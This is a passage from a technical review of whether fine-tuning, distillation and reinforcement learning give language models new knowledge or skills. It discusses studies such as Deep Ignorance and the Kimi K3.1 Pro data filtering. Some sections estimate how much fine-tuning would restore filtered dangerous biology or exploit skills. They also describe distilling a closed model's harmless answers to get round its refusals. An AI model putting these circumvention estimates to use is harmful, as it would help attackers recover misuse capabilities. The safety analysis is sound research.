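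Their method, EntiGraph, produces this variety in two steps. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in an article. It then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that article. An article with 50 such items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets, and each can lead to a different text. From the 1.3 million original tokens, the team generated 455 million, or about 350 for each original one.

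Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy on the questions by about the same number of points. Training on all 455 million synthetic tokens improved accuracy 80% as much as giving the model access to the articles while it answered. The model retained the new knowledge after instruction tuning and could summarise an article when given only its title and author. The fine-tuned model also did better than the original base model when both could look up passages.

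The training used 455 million tokens, or 0.003% of the about 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues note leading open models train on. Under the right conditions, then, training can add knowledge with very little compute relative to pretraining. But the text depended on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one being trained, and the comparison leaves out the compute GPT-4 used to write it. The 265 documents are also a small addition for a network of this size, whatever limit there may be on the facts it can store per parameter.

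These experiments suggest that the difficulty Gekhman and colleagues found lies largely in how training presents the facts. None of them shows that a base model becomes unable to learn facts once pretraining ends. They also show that adding a body of knowledge requires having it in writing and training the model on much more text than the original documents contain.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

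A developer could try to use this difficulty as a safeguard. If the pretraining text contains nothing about a dangerous subject, the model has no hidden knowledge of it for a few examples to bring out, and anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could be misused. The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

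Researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. For a less strictly filtered model, they used a second program in the final stage to identify harmless documents that the word list had flagged, and kept those. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering changed the content of the training data but not the amount.

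The main test used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. On other subjects, including ordinary school and college biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

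The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models stayed well behind the unfiltered one for most or all of this training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid one such safeguard but did not change the filtered models' scores.

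This is the clearest case so far of pretraining limiting what a given amount of fine-tuning can reach. But the amount was very small:

$$\frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.06\%.$$

This is also the compute ratio. Each run took 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The lowest ratio among the Codex, Minerva and Llemma models was 2%, which for this model would be 11 billion tokens, or 36 times the 305 million used. The filter had also removed far more text than that, about 47 billion tokens if the deleted documents were of average length, although most of those were probably harmless. So the result is weak evidence about what someone with a larger budget could achieve.

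Fine-tuning on a larger budget would require more text as well as more chips. The papers used for fine-tuning contained about 150 million tokens, and the models were trained on them twice. Mathematics and code fill billions of web pages, but a narrow scientific subject may not, so someone trying to restore knowledge of it could run short of text before money. For such a subject, the data allowance in the definition of a pretraining ceiling may matter more than the compute allowance.

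O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the last stage of pretraining, expecting it to make the models more resistant. It hardly helped, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false text often raised their scores. They suspect exposure to biological language made the models better at spotting likely answers. If so, some of the improvement from fine-tuning on real papers could have the same cause, and the models may have regained even less knowledge than their scores suggest.

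Filtering had no comparable effect on how well the models could use a document they were given. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each. The filtered models did well because they could read the information they lacked. A model with a search tool can often find what its pretraining left out. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person able to run that search could read the result without a model's help. That is reasonable for looking up a single fact, but less so when a model can combine many sources better than its user can.

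### How the effect of filtering changes with size

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how data filtering works as models grow. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities to remove, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

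They also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about food-borne disease, and a document filter must either discard the article or keep the sentence. In the stronger of two versions, the token filter replaces medical tokens with a blank marker, and the model never learns to predict them. For any given loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

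Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ ends up with loss $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model would need only $C_0(L)$ to reach the same loss, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

The slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was over 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

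The figure of 7,000 comes from extending a trend past the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained, which had 61 million parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with 7,000 times less computation would therefore be about 84 times smaller, with around 21 million parameters. The figure also measures how little medicine a model learns from filtered text, not how hard medicine is to add later.

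Researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such text matched that of a model pretrained on unfiltered data. Filtering medical content out of pretraining delayed the match but did not prevent it. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model pretrained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one that had read the medical text and then undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to erase a subject. A model pretrained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

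The second number is less encouraging than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering whole documents beat later safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two studies differed in the subjects they filtered, how strictly they filtered, the safeguards they compared against, and how they measured recovery, one by test questions and the other by loss. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it can answer questions about them. Still, the gap between 1.5 and 13 suggests that how thoroughly a developer filters matters a great deal.

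Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves a larger model further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but that the larger model needs a smaller share of its pretraining compute to catch up. Both can hold because pretraining budgets grow so fast with model size. A smaller share may still be more tokens, so an outsider could have to spend more on training to close the gap.

### Strong general skill and a narrow omission

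The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and the company left out some training material when it trained K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as later training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the middle stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

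Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allows three attempts at each. Removing the security data lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%. K3 scored 33%, so the published version achieved about five-sixths of the gain over K3 without that data. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which may be the fairer description when scores are near the top of the scale.

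Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so the comparison isn't the hacking equivalent of *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro inherits K3's pretraining, which very probably included a lot of public writing about computer security. Moonshot mostly withheld further study and practice. The 9.5 points show how little this achieved in a model that already programmed well and went on to practise programming in hundreds of other domains.

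K3 may be an example of an accidental omission. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. One explanation it offers is that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the training data contained few such answers. This is conjecture, although a US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If the explanation is right, the gap did not last long once training continued.

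An outside company has since closed it too. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a programming model made from K3 by reinforcement learning alone, with security among the training tasks. On ExploitBench, another test of exploiting software flaws, and on ExploitGym, a harder one, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Training after Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
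| Kimi K3, tested by NIST | None | 32% | – |
| SWE-2 | Cognition's earlier reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 | Moonshot's, with security data removed | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| SWE-2.1 | Cognition's, with security tasks included | 80.0% | 27.3% |

NIST, the US standards agency, measured the first score and Cognition measured the others, so differences in set-up may account for a few points, but not for a rise from about a third to 80%. Cognition started from K3, not K3.1 Pro, so it didn't have to undo Moonshot's filtering. K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot's decision in October didn't affect what others could build from them.

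Rival models also limit what one developer's restraint can achieve. Constantin reports that Moonshot measured another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7% on the in-house test, above the published K3.1 Pro. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro leads by a wide margin, with Cognition reporting 31.1% for a version of V4.1-Flash. This reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any single hacking score, including the 9.5-point difference.

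The effects of omitting material from pretraining should last longer for knowledge a model has to read than for skills it can practise, so biology and hacking may respond differently. Much of hacking consists of reading code, guessing what it will do and running it to check. A model that programs well can already do most of this, and the computer gives immediate feedback, so practice can replace much of the missing text. A model can't discover the result of a virology experiment by practising on a computer, so it has to read the result somewhere.

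These experiments don't show how long a gap in knowledge would last in a model as capable as K3. A more capable model gets more from each document it is given, so it depends less on stored knowledge. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that it would also learn a missing subject with a smaller share of its pretraining compute. Testing this would require a model of K3's size whose pretraining had left the subject out from the beginning. Moonshot's experiment began too late, and the models in the other two experiments were hundreds of times smaller.

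## Does training on a stronger model's answers give a model new skills?

Distillation trains a base model on a stronger model's solutions to many problems, including ones the base model can't solve. It has produced some of the largest published gains from fine-tuning, but in early attempts the trained models mostly copied the stronger model's style.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

The simpler form of distillation, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers, needs only text, which anyone with access to the teacher can collect. The other form uses the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If $P_T(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$ at some position, training usually reduces

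$$D(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_v P_T(v)\,\ln\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree. Companies that sell access to a model often hide these probabilities, but anyone can compute them from an open-weight teacher.

A teacher's written answers and its token probabilities can both carry information that the student's own attempts never would. If a student completes a 20-step task only once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning will rarely have a success to reward, whereas one written solution shows the student every step. Token probabilities also show which alternatives the teacher considered plausible. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) cites a study in which these probabilities passed on memorised associations that the student had never directly observed.

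Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, showed that how much a model gains from training on answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model on up to eight of its own correct solutions to each of MATH's 7,500 training problems. Its accuracy on 500 test problems barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead trained it on solutions by a copy that had been trained with reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%. That teacher had started from the same base model, so a gain from distillation doesn't necessarily mean the student received outside knowledge.

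### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups reported that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming stayed flat or fell as the team added more of this data.

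The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original LLaMA to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, the best imitation model compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms in a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

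Imitation worked better on a narrower task. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate models on them. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT output | 10 | 15 |
| Short questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

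The larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. It probably didn't learn many of the tested facts from 6,000 examples. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so training on short answers raises scores and training on chatty ones lowers them. Answer format may therefore explain much of both the gain and the loss.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that modest fine-tuning only helps extract them. They also found that larger base models did much better than smaller ones trained on the same answers. But they acknowledged that a far larger and more varied set of answers might close the gap with ChatGPT, since theirs was on the order of a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset. ChatGPT also rarely wrote out long reasoning, so their training data contained little of the reasoning behind its answers.

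### Learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning at length, including false starts and checks, before it answers. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, without any reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For comparison, the team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps.

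| Test (one attempt) | Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The first model scored only 60.0% even when the team had it answer each AIME problem 64 times and took its most common answer. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. But for someone who already has the teacher's answers, distillation was clearly the better way to improve this base model.

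That could still be elicitation, because R1's answers might just be a better guide to abilities the base model already had. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation on a small number of examples beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. The distilled model tried more alternative approaches and showed more awareness of its own reasoning. A few examples can demonstrate such habits, though they are too few to contain much mathematics.

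Comparing models over repeated attempts is a better test. Yue and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts, whereas in their reinforcement learning experiments the base models caught up with the trained models when both had enough attempts. They concluded that distillation had introduced reasoning patterns the base model lacked.

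That result came from a single pair of models, but Kim and colleagues found the same with the 1.5-billion-parameter versions. With 256 attempts per problem, the distilled model solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (70.0%) and the base model solved 17 (56.7%). The base model solved no more with 512 attempts.

To find out why, they distilled another copy of the base model from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. They used only MATH training problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so that the student would learn the teacher's way of reasoning but no new knowledge. Accuracy on the MATH test rose from 60% to 68%, but the student's advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Of the 18 test problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the new student never solved 7, while the student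 distilled from R1 never solved 2. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation expands what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge well enough to support that conclusion. The base model had solved 97.2% of the training problems at least once, so the rule excluded only about 200 of the 7,500. The two students differed far more in the amount of training data, at most 30,000 solutions against 800,000, and they had different teachers. A teacher's solution to a problem the student can already solve may also use a theorem that is new to the student. The experiment does show that a strong teacher can raise a student's accuracy without increasing the range of problems the student can solve.

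### What a thousand examples can do

In early 2025, two projects got strong results by fine-tuning on 1,000 or fewer examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then lengthened the model's reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to end, which raised the score to 56.7%. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH from 817 examples.

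*LIMO* interprets this as elicitation. It argues that recent models have seen so much mathematics in pretraining that a few good examples of extended problem solving are enough to bring out the ability. On this view, success depends on whether the model already has the necessary knowledge and on how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge.

Two details of the Gemini experiment support this interpretation. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct. A student model can't learn much new mathematics from solutions that are wrong nearly half the time, but it can learn to work carefully and check its steps. The choice of examples still mattered. AIME results were around 30% worse on average when Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples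 at random, or selected only for length or only for variety.

A thousand examples did not exhaust what this model could gain, however. These students all started from versions of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Student | Examples | Teacher | Teacher's AIME 2024 score | Student's AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 50.0% |
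| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 72.6% |

The last two models had the same teacher, but one was trained on 47 times as many examples and scored 9.3 points higher, or about three more problems out of 30. Most of the improvement over the original 26.7% therefore needed relatively little data, as the elicitation account predicts. The rest took far more data, which fits teaching better, although the two training sets also differed in content.

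### Weaker and smaller students

If distillation mainly draws out existing knowledge, a base model that knows less should gain less from it. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same data:

| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
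| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

The student model's size clearly matters, at least up to about 32 billion parameters, but specialised preparation seems to matter less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had received extensive extra training in mathematics, while Llama 8B was a general model, yet after distillation they were only 5 points apart on AIME. With 800,000 worked examples, a student may be able to make up for much of what its pretraining lacked. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that models distilled from high-quality answers consistently beat those trained directly on human-written data, in line with earlier work on distillation by Busbridge and colleagues.

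A very small student can struggle to learn from a very strong teacher. *DOPD* (2026) summarises several studies in which a more powerful teacher did not always produce a better student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model got a more useful training signal from seeing correct solutions in its own style than from larger models. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the best signal on one task. The paper measured signal quality, not the students' accuracy after training.

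*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) measured accuracy and found that distillation made students worse on some tasks. But when one teacher was much better than another at a task, the benefit of the better teacher usually outweighed the difficulty of learning from it. DeepSeek's smallest student fits this pattern. It had about 1/450 as many parameters as its teacher, R1, yet its AIME score was three times the 9.3% that DeepSeek reports for GPT-4o.

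### Separating facts from skills

Pretraining data is too vast for anyone to be sure what a model had already learned before distillation. Tang and Yang avoided this problem by filling 25 tables with random digits, which a model could learn only by memorising them. They trained four language models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters to recall 20 of the tables and to use them in chains of calculations, where each step uses the previous result. The models had not learned the other five tables, and they almost always failed at branching calculations, which require working out separate parts and combining them later.

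The team gave some teachers the missing tables and others practice in branching, then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its token probabilities at every position. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes. Students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with structures that neither they nor their teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra skill. Students of the teacher with the missing tables answered only 13.1% of simple questions about them, and only 15.7% with 32 attempts.

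The cause was the training objective. On-policy distillation usually minimises $D(P_S\,\|\,P_T)$, known as reverse KL, which swaps the two models in the earlier formula and so weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 0.99 under the teacher and 0.001 under the student, and both spread the rest evenly over the wrong digits. A training step pushes up the student's score for the right digit in proportion to

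$$\begin{aligned}
\text{usual form:}\quad & P_T-P_S=0.989,\\
\text{reversed form:}\quad & P_S\left[\ln\frac{P_T}{P_S}+D(P_S\,\|\,P_T)\right]\approx 0.0115.
\end{aligned}$$

The push toward the right answer is about 86 times weaker in the reversed form, because the student gives that answer very little probability. When Tang and Yang switched to the usual form, recall of the missing tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Training on a teacher's written answers resembles the usual form, since it also trains the student to predict what the teacher would write. An evaluator who tried only on-policy distillation with the reversed form, its common objective, could wrongly conclude that a base model can't acquire the missing facts.

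A test on real material gave a similar but weaker result. A teacher that correctly answered 84.6% of questions about events in 2026 didn't improve its student's score on them. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more problems. The events teacher's student also solved 4 more of the math problems, so chance may account for some of the 13.

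The branching result is the best evidence here that distillation can pass on a general method, since the method carried over to new structures. It is less certain that the method was new to these models, which had probably seen plenty of arithmetic with brackets in pretraining. The initial training on chains may have taught them to ignore the brackets. Other studies from 2026 disagree about on-policy distillation. Tang and Yang report that it raised Qwen3's pass@64 in mathematics where reinforcement learning did not, but they also cite work in which undistilled models caught up when given more attempts. Another group matched the gains from on-policy distillation without a teacher, by suppressing tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

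### A ceiling that depends on future teachers

Li and Liu point out that what supervised training can teach a model depends entirely on where the demonstrations come from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that the results of distillation depend on the teacher's quality and how much reasoning it supplies.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) isolates the teacher's effect by training the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same procedure under different teachers. A student taught by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.1 on summary quality. A student taught by a non-reasoning model of the same size as that teacher scored 56.9, no better than the base model before this training, within the margin of error. A third teacher, used with extra synthetic data, produced a student that scored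 71.0 on summaries but was the best of the three at classification, scoring 66.3 while the other two scored 55.3 and 57.8.

The teachers available also change over time. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's answers later brought its AIME score to 72.6%, but no test in September could have included those answers. If the budget in the definition of a pretraining ceiling allows answers from other models, it must therefore specify which models, or at least a date. New teachers can only raise the ceiling, so an estimate made at release applies at best to the teachers that exist then.

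A student usually scores below its teacher, as all four students did in the table of Qwen2.5-32B models, but the teacher's score isn't a firm limit. DeepSeek trained its distilled models without reinforcement learning and expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

A better teacher doesn't always make the older model more dangerous. If the teacher's weights are also public, an attacker can normally use the teacher itself, and distillation mainly offers a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Distillation is more worrying when the teacher is a closed model that refuses dangerous requests but answers ordinary questions in mathematics, science and programming. An attacker could train an open-weight model on those harmless answers and then use its improved reasoning for a task the teacher would have refused. The teacher's safeguards would still keep some specialist knowledge out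 of the training data, so the danger is greatest for tasks that depend more on reasoning than on facts.

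## Does reinforcement learning go beyond what the base model could already do?

Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. In RL, a model learns only from its own attempts and their scores, not from a teacher's solutions. This suggests that RL can make a base model more reliable but can't enable it to solve problems it had no chance of solving. Several studies of mathematics support this. Other studies report that RL-trained models still outperform their base models when both get many attempts at each problem, mostly on tasks that require combining several steps.

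### Why hard problems give no signal

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then gives the attempt a weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If every attempt fails, then every weight is zero, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

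Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training allows 16 attempts each time it visits a problem. The chance that a visit produces at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{16}\approx 0.16\%.$$

The model would need about 625 visits to problems like this to get one useful signal. With a success rate of 1%, about 15% of visits would give a signal, and with 10%, about 81% would. A lone success among 16 attempts gets a large weight, about 3.9, against −0.26 for each failure, so the algorithm makes good use of rare successes. Drawing 1,024 attempts per visit instead of 16 would raise the chance of a signal from 0.16% to nearly 10%, but generating them would take 64 times as much compute.

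This calculation treats the success rate as fixed. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier problems can raise its success rate on a harder one that has never produced a training signal. Much of the disagreement among the studies is about how far this effect can extend.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the idea of a limit a mathematical form. Imagine a good solver $\pi$ that writes answers to the task, and a pretrained model $\hat\pi$. They define

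$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\geq N\right],$$

where $x$ is a random prompt and $y$ is the good solver's answer to it. This is the share of good answers that the pretrained model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the good solver is, so a low value is better. If the solver writes a particular solution 10% of the time and the pretrained model writes it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. The solution then counts as missing for $N=100$ but not for $N=10{,}000$.

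They prove that in best-of-$N$ sampling, where the model makes about $N$ attempts and a checker picks the best, the result falls short of the good solver by an amount proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, up to constants. For algorithms like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The proof applies to a model that stays the same through all $N$ attempts, whereas RL changes the model during training.

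The theory also gives a reason not to judge a base model by its next-token loss alone. Loss averages over all text, while coverage depends on rare good answers. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, a model's average fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. Two base models with similar losses could therefore differ greatly in how often they produce good answers for RL to reinforce.

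### Base models catch up in mathematics

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether RL takes a model beyond what its base could already do. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained by RL on math problems. The RL versions always did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Another RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base on the AIME competition but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Tests of programming and of math with images showed the same pattern.

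Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves. During training, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. RL had made the model more likely to use approaches that often worked and less likely to use ones that worked only occasionally. Sampling the trained model more randomly recovered only part of the loss. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and quadrupling the number of attempts per problem during training helped only slightly.

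Even where the base model's curve crosses above the RL model's, the RL model could still solve some problems that the base model can't. Yue and colleagues checked for this on AIME and found that the base model could also solve nearly all the problems the RL model could. This is stronger evidence for a limit than the curves are.

Yue and colleagues' other argument is weaker. They used perplexity, which averages the surprise over all the tokens in a text, to measure how predictable the RL model's solutions were to the base model. The solutions were about as predictable as the base model's more typical writing, so they concluded that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning. But a rare decisive step barely changes an average. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than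 1%. The test also used only two problems.

### What changes in a trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for such decisive tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Inserting tokens at about 4% of positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain.

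Some of the effect came from the first word. The RL model nearly always opens with "Alright", and making the base model do the same was enough alone to raise its score to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait", another word the RL model often uses, at positions chosen by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. When the base model opened with "Alright" and then used its own most probable token at the points of disagreement, it scored 14.7%. The choice of token at each point therefore mattered, and a rule that only made the base model sound more reflective could not replace it.

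The 4% figure understates the change. In the 38 successful answers the team examined closely, the RL model supplied about 240 tokens each. Most were ordinary changes of wording, but each changed the text the base model continued from, and the answers grew to nearly twice their usual length. A person who made 240 corrections to someone else's proof could contribute a great deal of mathematics. The experiment shows that the base model can produce most of a solution when the RL model supplies these tokens, but not that the base model could have chosen them itself.

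The test with many attempts gives more direct evidence of a limit. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. The combination solved 67.5%, significantly more than the RL model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL model had apparently learned useful choices, but its attempts had also become less varied, so it could no longer solve some of the problems where those choices help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this result does not establish that RL creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

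Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can try to interpret. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a short run of RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as line breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Accuracy under a grader that required a particular answer format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Boosting the same features in the original model, without changing its weights, raised accuracy under the same grader to 19.2%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of this gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

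They then took a math-specialised model of the same size and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. Within 64 random attempts, the model without RL solved all 29. This is clear evidence that RL elicited an existing ability, but the problems were well within the model's reach, since it already solved them on 23.5% of single attempts. School word problems like these are therefore a poor test of whether RL can add an ability that the model lacked.

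### Longer training

However, when the same researchers continued the first model's training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, scored without regard to format. Almost all the change in layout features came in the first 50 steps, while mathematics improved gradually. A study that stops training early may therefore measure mostly changes in formatting.

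Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that prolonged RL can expand what a model can solve. A companion report from NVIDIA, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes such a run. It started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000 at $2 an hour. Without intervention, long runs became unstable or stopped improving. NVIDIA's team addressed this partly by sampling more randomly during training and resetting the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that the algorithm uses to limit how much the model changes.

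Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain again came from formatting, so it is weaker evidence of new ability than its size suggests. The starting model put its answers in the notation it had learned for mathematics instead of the tags the puzzle grader required, so it failed even simple arithmetic. The trained model often made no meaningful progress on the harder kinds of puzzle, which the team attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They suggest further fine-tuning data to give the model a start on these tasks, which is consistent with RL needing some initial success.

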